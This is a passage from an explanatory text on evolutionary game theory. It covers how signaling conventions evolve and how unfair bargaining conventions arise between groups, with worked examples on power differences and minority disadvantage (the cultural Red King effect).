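For a given share $s$ of signalers, the lead is smallest, at $\tfrac12 s(1-s)$, when the two muddled types are equally common. This minimum is positive whenever the population contains both signalers and others.

Skyrms uses relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution is from another, to prove that signalers take over. If $p_i$ are the shares in the target population and $x_i$ the current ones, the relative entropy is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/x_i)$, summed over the strategies present in the target. Here the target contains only signalers, so it equals $\log(1/s)$, where $s$ is the signalers' current share. Under the replicator equation it falls at a rate equal to the signalers' payoff advantage over the population average. It therefore falls along every path that starts with some signalers, and it can stop falling only at zero, when everyone is a signaler.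 The result doesn't depend on the exact equation, because the signalers' share rises under any rule by which above-average strategies grow.

The takeover can be slow. If 1% of the population are signalers and the rest are split evenly between the two muddled types, signalers earn 0.505 and the average is 0.50005. Under the discrete rule, their share takes about fifty rounds to double and a little over a hundred to reach one half. Correlated encounters speed this up. There is no threshold as there was in the demand game, so any positive correlation gives rare signalers an immediate lead over an even mix of muddled types.

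### "A moral certainty"

In 1996 Skyrms concluded from such models that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty." Jacob Bernoulli had called an event "morally certain" if its probability was so close to certainty that nobody could perceive the difference.

The three-strategy model can't support such a general claim by itself, because it leaves out the opposite code and everyone who ignores signals. Combining all four ways of calling with all four ways of responding gives 16 strategies. Huttegger proved that if the two states are equally likely, almost every starting population still ends up with a signaling system, meaning that a randomly chosen one does so with probability 1. Each code evolves from half of the starting populations.

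The proof uses the fact that sender and receiver always get the same payoff, so the population's average payoff rises along every path of the replicator dynamics until the population reaches a resting point. Pooling, where nobody's calls carry information and everyone earns 1/2, is such a point. It is unstable because a few people who share a code earn 1/2 from the others but 1 from each other, so they spread.

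The game doesn't distinguish between call A meaning "there is a leopard" and call A meaning "climb". Huttegger acknowledges this objection, which limits how much of human meaning the model can explain. He also acknowledges that an account of signals does not show that logic rests on convention, the claim that was Quine's larger target. But the circularity is gone, since the players arrive at a shared code without already having a language.

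### When one state is much more likely

Now suppose that 90% of the predators are leopards. Partners who always climb are right 90% of the time without listening. If half of the lookouts always call A and the other half always call B, everyone earns 0.9. A newcomer who climbs on A and hides on B hides half of the time, whichever predator is present, and earns only 0.5. When the predators were equally likely, a newcomer who followed a code earned as much as everyone else. Here listeners earn so much less that they die out before enough informative lookouts appear.

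Huttegger proved that when the two states of the world are not equally likely, a share of starting points leads to populations whose signals carry no information. This share grows as one state becomes more likely. In his simulations with one state close to certain, nearly as many starting points led to these populations as to signaling systems.

In Skyrms's *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of his 2010 book *Signals*, he quotes his claim of 1996 and withdraws it with the words "I was wrong." He also gives reasons to think that the damage is limited:

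- Pooling is most likely to evolve where it does the least harm. At 90–10 it costs people a tenth of what they could get, and at 60–40 it costs them four tenths.
- Payoffs can make up for probabilities. If eagles are nine times rarer than leopards but escaping one is worth nine times as much, the game works as if they were equally common.
- Occasional random changes of strategy, which modellers call mutation, help signals to evolve. Josef Hofbauer and Huttegger calculated that if senders and receivers mutate at the same low rate, signaling almost always evolves until the likelier state has a probability between 0.78 and 0.79. Above that, pooling can persist. If receivers experiment twice as often as senders, pooling is always unstable.

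Correlation also helps, though much more is needed when the states are not equally likely. When their probabilities are 80% and 20%, Skyrms puts the correlation at which pooling becomes unstable at about 0.45. Calculating it from the payoffs gives 3/7, or about 0.43. For probabilities of 90% and 10%, the same calculation gives 2/3, which is higher than the relatedness of full siblings (1/2).

### Two words for one thing, one word for two

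With three states, signaling can fail to evolve even if all of them are equally likely. Add a snake, for which the right response is to stand still, and a third call, C. There are now six perfect codes, one for each way of matching calls to predators. Consider a population that uses none of them:

- all lookouts call A for both leopards and eagles, and for snakes half of them call B and half call C;
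- all partners stand still on B or C, and on A half of them climb and half hide.

People who always respond correctly to snakes, but to leopards and eagles only half of the time, get an average payoff of $\tfrac13(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12) = \tfrac23$. A perfect code would give them 1, and ignoring the calls would give them 1/3. Theorists call this partial pooling because the signals identify snakes but don't distinguish leopards from eagles.

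The population has two calls for snakes and could use one of them to tell eagles from leopards. Suppose a few lookouts start calling A for leopards, B for eagles and C for snakes. Half the partners climb when they hear A, all stand still when they hear B, which is wrong for an eagle, and all respond correctly to C. The new lookouts earn $\tfrac13(\tfrac12 + 0 + 1) = \tfrac12$. A few partners who follow the same code are always right about leopards, always wrong about eagles and right about snakes half the time, so they also earn 1/2. Both types earn 1/6 less than everyone else and die out.

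This reform would succeed if the population were less mixed. If every lookout called C for snakes and every partner climbed on A, nobody would use call B. The newcomers would then earn 2/3 with the existing population, as its members do with each other, and 1 when they met other newcomers. A different perfect code can invade each of the four unmixed versions of the population, but no perfect code can invade the mixed ones.

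Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, simulated the full three-state game with the discrete replicator dynamics. About 4.7% of the starting points led to partial pooling, and the rest led to a perfect code. Huttegger and Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, proved by different methods that partial pooling attracts some populations. The proof is useful because very slow change can look like a resting point in a simulation. Huttegger compares partial pooling with the ambiguity of natural languages, where one word can have several meanings and several words can have the same one.

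The difficulty also arises without the replicator equation, when individuals learn by repeating what has worked. *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* finds that such learners always develop a perfect code when there are two states, but can end up pooling when there are more. Pooling is less likely if they also move away from what has failed.

Maynard Smith's concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy is a poor guide to which signaling strategies will evolve. Karl Wärneryd showed in 1993 that perfect codes are the only evolutionarily stable strategies in these games, but a population can also settle into a state that is not evolutionarily stable, as long as no newcomer does better and nothing disturbs the population enough to dislodge it.

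### What mutation changes

The mixed populations that lump leopards and eagles together all earn 2/3, so selection does not favour one over another. Random changes can therefore move a population from one to the next until it reaches an unmixed version, which a perfect code can invade. Huttegger concludes that partial pooling, unlike a signaling system, can't withstand chance drift.

Huttegger and colleagues added mutation to the model. With 1% mutation, and only the strategies most relevant to the example above, the whole set of partial-pooling states shrinks to a single unstable point. In simulations of the full game with mutation rates of 1% and 0.1%, every population developed a nearly perfect code. They did not prove this for the full game, which was too large to analyse in the same way. Escape from the unstable point is slow. Its two unstable directions have eigenvalues of about 0.003,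 so a small departure takes about 230 units of time to double, compared with about eleven near the unstable saddle in the demand game.

They then simulated finite populations of senders and receivers. At each step, one member of each population copied a strategy, and more successful strategies were more likely to be copied. The table shows how often three-state populations reached a perfect or nearly perfect code.

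| Senders, and as many receivers | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 79.5% |

Small populations without mutation do worst because they can lose a strategy they need by chance and never get it back. Mutation restores lost strategies, but it also keeps producing people who get the code wrong. Populations with a working code averaged about 0.98 with 1% mutation and 0.90 with 5%. In large populations, 1% mutation made little difference over these runs, perhaps because escaping partial pooling takes so long.

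### Dialects

So far, everyone in the population has been equally likely to meet everyone else. In *Talking to Neighbors* (2005), Zollman placed 10,000 players on a grid whose opposite edges join, so that each has eight neighbours. They played the two-state game with their neighbours and copied the more successful ones. Both codes survived, each in its own regions. In a review also titled *Talking to Neighbors*, Bochman (2025) adds that a small proportion of starting points led instead to populations whose signals carried no information, but players with a code could invade them.

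The payoffs explain why the borders hold. Players get 1 on average from a neighbour with the same code and 0 from a neighbour with the other one, so someone whose eight neighbours all share her code earns 8, the maximum. Each of those neighbours sees her score, and any player with the other code next to them earns less, because he gets 0 from at least one neighbour. A three-by-three block of players with the same code is therefore enough to preserve it. Neither code gains ground at a straight border, because both earn the same there, whereas equal division spread across a similar grid.

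Calls in such a population have what Zollman calls regional meaning: a hearer who knows where the caller is from can tell exactly which predator is coming. The random-pairing model cannot explain these regional differences, because a population that settles on a perfect code in that model has only one. Real dialect borders move, however. *Spatial Evolution of Human Dialects* (Burridge 2017) models them as lines that tend to shorten, much as surface tension shortens the edge of a liquid. Population density and the shape of the coast also influence where the borders end up, so the final map is partly predictable.

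### Useful, but not the only one possible

Signaling differs from bargaining in that nobody gains when others misunderstand. In the demand game, a population's average payoff can fall as it evolves. In the population that started with 80% modest players, the average fell from 0.365 to about 0.34 over eight rounds as greedy players spread. In a signaling game, the average never falls under the replicator dynamics, so any convention that emerges gives people an average payoff at least as high as they had before, even if it isn't the best convention available.

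A community with a perfect code may come to think of call A as the natural word for a leopard, although B would have worked just as well. The benefit of a code depends on who else uses it. Two people from regions with opposite codes earn 0 when they meet, while two people who ignored each other's calls and always climbed would earn 1/2. A useful convention can therefore leave people worse off with outsiders than no convention would, unless they can tell where the other person comes from.

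## How do unfair conventions arise between groups?

People can often tell where somebody comes from by their accent, dress or skin colour. Modellers call such a group marker a tag. Suppose half of a population wears green and the other half yellow, and colour is unrelated to needs or abilities. Each person can then ask for one amount from people wearing her own colour and a different amount from people wearing the other.

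When two people of the same colour bargain, colour makes no difference, so each group ends up either dividing equally or in a modest-greedy mixture, as before. But when a green person meets a yellow one, each knows the other's colour, so colour can determine who asks for 60% and who asks for 40%. Strangers without colours could not settle on a 60–40 split because they had no way to tell which of them should ask for 60%.

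### One equation for each group

Let $x_i$ be the share of greens who make demand $i$ when they meet a yellow person, and $y_j$ the share of yellows who make demand $j$ when they meet a green one. Assume that people copy only members of their own group, who face the same partners as they do. The replicator dynamics then becomes a pair of equations:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\Big(\sum_j y_j\,\pi(i \mid j) - \bar f_{\text{green}}\Big), \qquad \frac{dy_j}{dt} = y_j\Big(\sum_i x_i\,\pi(j \mid i) - \bar f_{\text{yellow}}\Big).$$

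Here $\bar f_{\text{green}}$ and $\bar f_{\text{yellow}}$ are the groups' average payoffs from these meetings. The payoff a green gets from a given demand depends only on what yellows demand, and vice versa.

Suppose all greens ask for 2/3 and all yellows ask for 1/3. A green who asks for 1/2 or 1/3 gets only that much, and a yellow who asks for 1/2 or more gets nothing. Because anyone who deviates alone does worse, the arrangement is a strict equilibrium, and any other demand made by only a few people soon dies out. Equal division and the reverse arrangement, in which yellows ask for 2/3 and greens for 1/3, are also strict equilibria.

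Unequal demands wasted a third of the cake in a single population, but between two groups they waste nothing, because every greedy player meets a modest one. The two groups together get as much as they would from equal division, so equal division no longer has the efficiency advantage that helped it spread among strangers.

The modest-greedy mixture, however, is no longer stable. Suppose that 51% of greens and 49% of yellows are greedy towards the other group and the rest are modest. The discrete replicator rule gives the following shares.

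| Round | Greedy greens | Greedy yellows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 57% | 42% |
| 10 | 87% | 7% |
| 15 | 99% | 0% |

In a single population, a surplus of greedy players lowers their own payoff, so the surplus disappears. With two groups, a surplus of greedy greens lowers the payoff of greedy yellows. More yellows become modest, which raises the payoff of greedy greens. Greens end up with 2/3, twice their average in the mixture. Yellows still get 1/3, although each would get 1/2 under equal division.

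### Agents who remember their opponents

Unfair norms also emerge when people learn from their own experience rather than by copying. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated agents who meet in random pairs and ask for 30%, 50% or 70% of a pie. Each agent remembers what her last few opponents demanded, expects the next one to do the same, and makes the demand that would get her the most on average. Occasionally she picks a demand at random. If half of her remembered opponents asked for 70% and the other half for 50%, she would expect to get 25% on average by asking for half, so she asks for 30%, which she expects to get every time.

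Axtell and colleagues began with 100 agents who all looked alike and who remembered ten opponents. Each agent played about once per period. In one run, nearly all of them expected equal division after 80 periods. In another run, which began from a different random state, the population was in what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state after 150 periods. Agents in this state either demand a lot or give in, and they get about a quarter of the pie on average, half of what equal division would give them. This state resembles the modest-greedy mixture, except that individuals often switch between the two demands as their memories change.

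The fractious state lasted for more than a billion periods, or 2.7 million years at one meeting a day. The time to reach equal division grows exponentially with group size and memory length. Ten agents who remembered 13 opponents and chose at random 10% of the time took over 100,000 periods on average, and those who remembered 18 took about a million. Equal division is stochastically stable in this model, but reaching it can take longer than any human society could last.

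Axtell and colleagues then made half of the agents dark and half light. The tag had no economic meaning, but agents kept separate memories of dark and light opponents. Four runs from different random starting points ended in four ways:

- everybody divided equally, both within and between the groups;
- the groups divided equally with each other and so did the darks among themselves, but the lights were fractious among themselves;
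- each group divided equally among its own members, but in meetings between the groups darks asked for 70% and lights for 30%;
- darks likewise dominated lights and divided equally among themselves, while the lights were fractious among themselves.

The fourth outcome took 260 periods to emerge. Axtell and colleagues describe it as "a divided underclass oppressed by a unified elite", although every agent made the demand she had reason to think was her best.

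Populations left such class systems too rarely for their duration to be measured. This was true even with only ten agents of each type, memories of ten opponents and random choices 10% of the time, which should have made leaving easy. Without tags, fractious groups needed only about a thousand periods to leave that state in the settings where leaving was easiest.

Their illustrations are single runs, so they show that class systems can arise from chance alone but not how often they do. According to O'Connor, the two groups in this model usually reach equal division but regularly reach the unfair conventions too. She lists several later models with the same general pattern, including the one in *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model* (Poza and colleagues, 2011), which replicates the original in detail.

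### Why people pay attention to tags

Axtell, Epstein and Young's agents distinguish dark tags from light ones because the modellers programmed them to. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), O'Connor gives a reason why people might start to use tags on their own. Many tasks go better if partners do different things, and they can use a tag to decide who does what.

Suppose one partner must stay with the children while the other goes to market. Staying gives 1 and going gives 3, but if both stay or both go, neither gets anything. Without tags, the replicator dynamics leads to a quarter of the population staying and three quarters going. Partners often make the same choice, and everyone averages 0.75.

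If greens go and yellows stay whenever the two colours meet, which is half of the time, greens get 3 in these meetings and yellows get 1. In the other half, people of the same colour still average 0.75. Across all meetings, greens average 1.875 and yellows 0.875, so even the yellows do better than they did before anyone paid attention to colour. Paying attention to colour can therefore spread even though it gives one group the worse role.

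Once people act on colour when they divide work, they can also act on it when they divide goods, and the unfair conventions of the demand game become possible. These conventions can arise even if nobody is prejudiced or less able. O'Connor names three preconditions: people recognise social categories, treat others differently according to category, and learn to do what benefits them.

She also makes a stronger claim, that gender exists in order to divide labour. In a review of the book, Watkins and Smead (2020) object that her models assume the categories they are meant to explain, because people who copy only their own gender must already distinguish men from women. In their own model of the same kind of game, everyone copies everyone else, and a strategy can distinguish either two genders or three eye colours. Of 1,000 random starting populations, 61.1% came to divide labour by eye colour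 and 38.9% by gender. Eye colour has an advantage because, when groups are equal in size, two thirds of random pairs differ in eye colour and only half differ in gender.

Watkins and Smead then added a strategy in which the taller partner takes one role and the shorter partner the other. This works for every pair, because no two people in the model are the same height. Populations settled on gender in 29.6% of the runs, eye colour in 45% and height in 25.3%. Using height gives the highest payoff once everyone does it, but a low payoff while few people do. They conclude that gender became the basis for dividing labour because sex was already salient, not because it was the most efficient option. This undermines the claim about why gender exists, but not the argument that unequal conventions will form around a category people already notice.

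### When one side has less to lose

So far, the two groups have been in the same position, and chance decided which got the better deal. Real groups often differ in their disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. A worker with savings can reject a bad offer more easily than one without.

Suppose that greens get a fallback payoff $D$ when demands clash, while yellows get nothing. To keep the calculation exact, let both sides choose only between asking for 1/3 and asking for 2/3. Greens then gain by being greedy as soon as more than $\frac{1/3 - D}{2/3 - D}$ of the yellows are modest. Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of modest greens and modest yellows. Dividing one replicator equation by the other and integrating gives the border between the two basins of attraction:

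$$p(1-p) = K\,q^{\,1-3D}(1-q),$$

where the constant $K$ makes the curve pass through the saddle. The last column of the table is the area on the greens' side of the curve.

| Greens' fallback | Modest yellows needed to make greed pay for greens | Starting points from which greens come out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1/6 | 33% | 61% |
| 1/4 | 20% | 70% |

With a fallback above 1/3, greens would never accept a third. But with a fallback of 1/4, the weaker group still ends up with the larger share from 30% of the starting points, so power improves a group's chances of getting that share but doesn't guarantee it. These percentages again treat all starting points as equally likely, and they leave out equal division.

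In *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, Bruner and O'Connor (2016) applied this idea to academics who divide the work and credit on a joint project. The senior partner may have a higher baseline of success, less to lose if the project fails, or more to gain from working alone. In all three cases, the less powerful partner can end up at a disadvantage. O'Connor explains that powerful people lose little when a bargain fails, so they are slower to learn to make low demands, and the other side adjusts first.

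A group can benefit in this way even if most of its members have no power. In *Power by Association*, LaCroix and O'Connor (2021) used a population of ten agents with memories, like those of Axtell and colleagues, and gave one member of one group a better fallback. The higher this fallback was, the more often the whole group ended up with the larger share. Agents who had dealt with the powerful member expected the rest of the group to be just as unyielding, so they demanded less from everyone in it.

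LaCroix and O'Connor show how a fallback can reverse a convention, using an example in which two players each ask for 4, 5 or 6 out of 10. Player 1 remembers Player 2 asking for 5 once and for 6 three times. With no fallback, her best choice is to ask for 4, and she would keep doing so forever. With a fallback of 4, she does slightly better by asking for 5, because she now gets 4 even if the bargain fails. If she then happens to ask for 6 twice in a row, Player 2 starts to give way, and she ends up with the larger share permanently.

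Power by association is weaker but still occurs when agents remember each partner separately, as long as they treat new partners the way they learned to treat others in the same group. A powerful member of the weaker group can also end up with less than a partner who has no power. LaCroix and O'Connor suggest this may help explain why women who earn at least as much as their husbands still tend to do more of the housework.

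Advantages can also accumulate. In one model in O'Connor's book, a group that gets the larger share has a better fallback in later bargaining. One group always ends up persistently ahead, and it is very likely the one that started with more power.

#### Which division should the stronger side expect?

If the two groups can choose among many splits, learning with rare mistakes gives a more precise answer. Young proved that the stochastically stable convention between two populations is the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two groups' gains. If greens have a fallback of 1/4 and yellows have none, greens get the share $s$ that maximises $(s - \tfrac14)(1-s)$, which is 5/8. As with equal division among strangers, the groups could take a very long time to reach this split.

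Economists and philosophers have proposed other solutions, which recommend different divisions when one party can use its share better than the other. For example, suppose two people with no fallback must share twelve acres, and the first can grow two sacks of grain per acre while the second can grow one.

- The egalitarian solution equalises their gains, so the first gets four acres and the second eight, and both have eight sacks.
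- The Nash solution gives each six acres, so the first has twelve sacks and the second six. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes gains proportional to the most each person could have hoped for, gives the same answer here.
- The utilitarian solution maximises the total harvest, so the first gets all twelve acres.

Bruner (2018), in *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms*, treated these solutions as strategies that people apply to any bargaining problem they meet. If two people follow solutions that recommend different divisions, they fail to agree and each gets only their fallback payoff. Once nearly everyone follows one solution, newcomers who follow another do no better and usually do worse. So each solution can last once a population has adopted it, and which one spreads depends largely on the population's starting mix of solutions.

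Bruner then let people who disagree revise the set of possible outcomes to reflect what they still have in common, and apply their solutions again. Under this procedure, the utilitarian solution is more stable than its rivals in some respects, though Bruner calls this result tentative. In his later work, evolution instead tended towards the Nash solution. The contrast suggests that how people handle disagreement matters as much as how strong their positions are.

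### Getting out of an unfair convention

When greens ask for 2/3 and yellows for 1/3, no individual can improve the outcome by acting alone. A green person who asks for half gives up 1/6 of the cake and helps no one, because the yellow person she meets still asks for only a third and the remaining sixth goes to waste.

Enough people acting together can change this convention, and the number needed depends on which side moves first. If a share $r$ of yellows starts to ask for half, greedy greens average $\tfrac23(1-r)$, while greens who ask for half always get half. Greens therefore do better by asking for half when more than a quarter of yellows have changed. If the greens move first, more than two thirds of them must change before a yellow person gains by asking for half.

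A quarter is a small share, but these yellows get nothing from greens until the greens respond. Under the replicator dynamics nobody imitates someone who earns nothing, so the resistance would collapse at once. It can last only if the yellows have another reason to continue, such as a promise to each other. O'Connor therefore thinks that change requires many people to act differently at the same time, and that this may be why it so often involves protest and revolt. She recommends creating places where disadvantaged groups can meet and coordinate.

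Her second recommendation is to reduce differences in power, for example by redistributing wealth and protecting the political influence of marginalised groups. The thresholds support this, since 40% of yellows must resist, instead of 25%, if greens have a fallback of 1/4. If yellows have that fallback, each one who resists loses only 1/12 of a cake per meeting instead of 1/3, and yellows gain by asking for half once one third of the greens have changed, instead of two thirds.

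O'Connor also suggests weakening the categories themselves. Popa and colleagues showed in 2021 that unfair conventions can't last if people are free to change their tags, because those who get the smaller share join the other group. They also found that unfairness is less likely to evolve when people often misidentify others' groups. Powerful groups therefore have an interest in markers that are obvious and hard to change. O'Connor points to sumptuary laws, which stopped members of oppressed groups from dressing like the privileged. She acknowledges that blurring categories is not always possible or desirable, and that many reforms need to recognise them.

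O'Connor doubts that moral education or training against bias will achieve much on its own. The models support only the narrower conclusion that education won't end an unfair convention unless it persuades enough people. If it persuades a tenth of greens to ask for half, a yellow person who does the same still gets nothing nine times out of ten, so she does better to keep asking for a third. If it persuades three quarters of them, the convention collapses. The models can't show how many people education would persuade, because nobody in them cares about fairness. O'Connor herself notes that participants in laboratory demand games almost always ask for half, even when they might gain by asking for more.

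The models also leave out coercion, as O'Connor acknowledges. The philosopher Charles Mills described a "racial contract" that white people made among themselves, excluding everyone else, and linked it to a history of conquest and slavery. People in the demand game can bargain or refuse freely, so the game can show that inequality can arise without violence, but not that violence played only a small part in producing real inequalities. Watkins and Smead think that power and historical precedent explain most real inequalities better than the subtler mechanisms in O'Connor's book, such as differences in group size.

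O'Connor compares inequity to a hydra whose heads grow back, and writes that we should not typically expect fairness where there are social categories. This claim is stronger than the result for two equal groups, which by her own account usually reach equal division in Axtell, Epstein and Young's model. It rests on differences in power, size and information between real groups, all of which make unfair conventions more likely.

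## Can being a minority be enough to lose out?

A difference in group size can make unfair conventions more likely. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, studied two groups with the same payoffs, abilities and way of learning, and let one of them shrink. The smaller it became, the more often it ended up with less. He called this the cultural Red King effect. It occurs in some models because the minority learns to deal with the majority faster than the majority learns to deal with it.

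The name "Red King" comes from biology. The Red Queen hypothesis, that species gain by evolving quickly, is named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. In 2003 Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed that when two species benefit from each other but can split the benefit in different ways, the slower-evolving species can get the larger share. O'Connor (2017) explains this in *The Cultural Red King Effect* with an example from Thomas Schelling. Two drivers race towards each other, and one throws his steering wheel out of the window. The other driver can still adapt, so he swerves.

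### How group size becomes learning speed

Suppose greens are a share $s$ of the population and everybody meets at random. Greens then meet yellows in a fraction $1-s$ of their encounters, and yellows meet greens in only a fraction $s$ of theirs. How a person treats the other group therefore matters more to a green's total payoff than to a yellow's. If people's habits towards their own group are unrelated to their habits towards the other, the two-group replicator equations become

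$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = (1-s)\,x_i\Big(\sum_j y_j\,\pi(i \mid j) - \bar f_{\text{green}}\Big), \qquad \frac{dy_j}{dt} = s\,y_j\Big(\sum_i x_i\,\pi(j \mid i) - \bar f_{\text{yellow}}\Big).$$

The only new terms are the factors $1-s$ and $s$. If greens are 10% of the population, they adapt nine times as fast as yellows.

Whether fast learning helps or hurts a group depends on which demand does best at the start. Suppose people can ask for 4, 5 or 6 out of 10, and a third of each group makes each demand. Asking for 4 always gets 4. Asking for 5 gets 5 two thirds of the time, or 3.33 on average, and asking for 6 gets 6 a third of the time, or 2 on average. Asking for 4 is best for both groups, but the faster learners switch to it first, and the slower ones then deal with people who ask for little.

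### A 10% minority, round by round

In an interview with Nautilus, O'Connor gave the example of a business or academic discipline that is 10% women and 90% men. To model such a case with the discrete replicator rule, suppose that people always split evenly with members of their own group and so get 5 each in those meetings.

In the first round, a green who asks yellows for 4 earns 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1 on average, compared with 3.3 for the average green, so the share of greens asking for 4 rises from 33% to 41%. A yellow who asks greens for 4 earns 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.9, compared with 4.81 for the average yellow, so the share of yellows asking for 4 rises only from 33% to 34%.

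| Round | Greens asking yellows for 4 | Yellows asking greens for 5 | Yellows asking greens for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 35% | 31% |
| 10 | 79% | 37% | 30% |
| 20 | 93% | 39% | 33% |
| 50 | 100% | 35% | 51% |
| 100 | 100% | 20% | 77% |
| 200 | 100% | 3% | 97% |

Greens do better asking for 4 than for 5 as long as more than 20% of yellows ask for 6. That share never falls below 30%, because yellows hardly change while the greens are adapting. From round 13 on, more than five sixths of greens ask for 4, and asking for 6 becomes the best choice for yellows.

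If the two groups are the same size, the same starting point leads to equal division. Both groups learn at the same pace, the greedy players in each die out before the other group gives in, and by round 50 about 98% of people ask for 5.

In the unequal outcome, a green averages 4.1 per meeting and a yellow 5.1, compared with 5 each under equal division. Each green loses 0.9, while each yellow gains only 0.1 because yellows rarely meet greens. People in the majority may therefore barely notice a convention that benefits them, even when it greatly harms the minority.

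### How often the minority loses

Bruner ran this game, with demands of 4, 5 and 6, from many random starting points. When the two groups were the same size, nearly 60% of runs ended in equal division, and each group got the larger share in about half of the rest. When the minority was 1% of the population, it got the smaller share in about 62% of runs and the larger share in less than 7%.

These figures follow from a short calculation. A tiny minority settles on a demand before the majority has noticeably changed, so the majority's starting mix of demands decides the outcome. The minority settles on 4 if more than 20% of the majority ask for 6 and fewer than two thirds ask for 4. If all starting mixes are equally likely, this happens 62% of the time, so the effect in this model is already at its limit with Bruner's 1% minority. The same calculation for other demands gives the following.

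| Possible demands | Tiny minority gets less | Equal division | Tiny minority gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 5, 5.5 | 80% | 17% | 2% |
| 4, 5, 6 | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| 3, 5, 7 | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| 2, 5, 8 | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| 1, 5, 9 | 3% | 53% | 43% |

The effect is strongest when the unequal split is mild, weakens at 3–7 and reverses at 2–8. This is because a demand of 2 is safe but yields little. Against an even mix of demands, asking for 2 yields 2 and asking for 8 yields an average of 2.67, so a fast learner is more likely to end up demanding 8 than 2. O'Connor follows biologists in calling the reversed effect a Red Queen effect.

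Other games can also reverse the effect. Bruner considered two groups who want to meet but prefer different places, one a coffeehouse and the other a teahouse. Against an undecided majority, members of the minority often do best by going to the place they prefer, and the majority then follows them there. When the coffee drinkers were 5% of the population, everyone met at the coffeehouse in over 64% of runs.

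Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, added the threat of a fight. Their 200 agents played hawk-dove, a game in which two doves share a prize, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight and both are harmed. In the baseline version, majorities tended to win when fights did a lot of harm and minorities when they did little. If every agent opened as a hawk, the majority came to dominate in nearly every setting, and if every agent opened as a dove, the minority usually did. Fast learners adapt to whatever they meet first, so a hostile start hurts them most and a friendly one helps them most.

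### Changing the model

**Learning rules.** Bruner found the effect under three other standard rules: the logit, Smith and Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. Under these, as under the replicator dynamics, strategies spread faster the better they do. The effect disappears under best-response dynamics. Under that rule, a fixed fraction of each group switches to the best reply in every round, so both groups adapt at the same rate however little is at stake. The effect returns in O'Connor's model, where agents choose best replies based on their own memories, as in Axtell, Epstein and Young's model. Minority members meet the other group more often, so their memories of it change faster.

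O'Connor simulated finite populations of 10, 20 or 100 agents who remembered between 2 and 20 encounters. Minorities did worse when the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5, and slightly better when it was 1 or 2, which fits the table above. With a low demand of 4.5, a large enough majority almost always ended up with the larger share. When she allowed nine demands, from 1 to 9, the minority had a small advantage.

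The minority's advantage became a clear disadvantage when O'Connor made her agents risk averse, so that each extra unit was worth less to them than the one before. Her formula values an amount $x$ at $3\ln(x+1)$. Against an even mix of the nine demands, an agent who cares only about the average amount does best by asking for 5, while an agent using her formula does best by asking for 3. Risk aversion also made minorities lose in the 2–8 game, where they had been ahead. O'Connor cites evidence that people with fewer assets are more risk averse, which would make the effect worse for minorities that are already poor.

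In another version, agents could be suspicious of the other group, sometimes making the high demand before they had ever met it. When the demands were 3, 5 and 7 and the majority made up 90% of the population, the majority got the larger share in about 20% of runs without suspicion and about 85% at the highest level of suspicion. Starting some agents with a norm that favoured the majority had a similar effect. O'Connor thinks this is relevant to workplaces that long employed almost only one group, where the few newcomers already faced discrimination elsewhere.

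Hannah Rubin and O'Connor found that minorities also do worse on fixed networks when the low demand is above 3, for a slightly different reason. If 10 greens and 90 yellows have 180 links between them, a green has 18 yellow partners on average and a yellow has two green ones. Someone with a single partner from the other group can tailor their demand to that partner's, asking for 6 if the partner asks for 4. Someone with 18 partners who make varied demands does best to make the low demand, which is safe. Rubin and O'Connor found no reversed effect on networks, because groups usually came to divide equally in the games where it might have appeared.

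#### Does it help to stay among one's own?

Bruner found that having people mostly meet members of their own group left the odds of each outcome unchanged, so it did not protect minorities. In a single population, by contrast, a modest tendency to meet one's own kind was enough to make equal division evolve.

With a correlation of $e$, greens meet yellows in a fraction $(1-e)(1-s)$ of their encounters, and yellows meet greens in a fraction $(1-e)s$ of theirs. Correlation therefore slows both groups' adaptation to each other by the same factor, and the population follows the same path at a lower speed. Sorting here pairs greens with greens regardless of what they demand of yellows, whereas in the single population it paired fair players with other fair players.

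Sorting reduces the harm to greens because fewer of their meetings are unequal. With $e = 0.2$, a 10% minority meets the majority 72% of the time instead of 90%, and its average payoff at the unequal outcome rises from 4.1 to 4.28.

#### What if people can't tell the groups apart?

Mistakes about who belongs to which group protect the minority much better. Bruner found a disadvantage for a 25% minority only when people correctly identified the other person's group more than 95% of the time. When they made more mistakes, equal division became overwhelmingly likely.

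The reason is that yellows mostly meet other yellows. Suppose everyone asks their own group for 5, while yellows ask greens for 6 and greens ask yellows for 4. A yellow who mistakes another yellow for a green asks for 6 and usually gets nothing. If people make this kind of mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, being greedy towards greens pays only if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{s}{5+s}.$$

The limit on errors in recognising group membership is 4.8% for a 25% minority, which matches Bruner's result. It is 2% for a 10% minority and 0.2% for a 1% minority. So the smallest minorities, which are the most likely to lose out when everyone recognises them perfectly, are also those whose disadvantage is most easily undone by mistakes. Bruner expects the effect to be especially likely where groups differ by race or gender, since people seldom misjudge these. That seems right for large minorities, but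 for very small ones even occasional errors would undo the disadvantage.

### A test with real money

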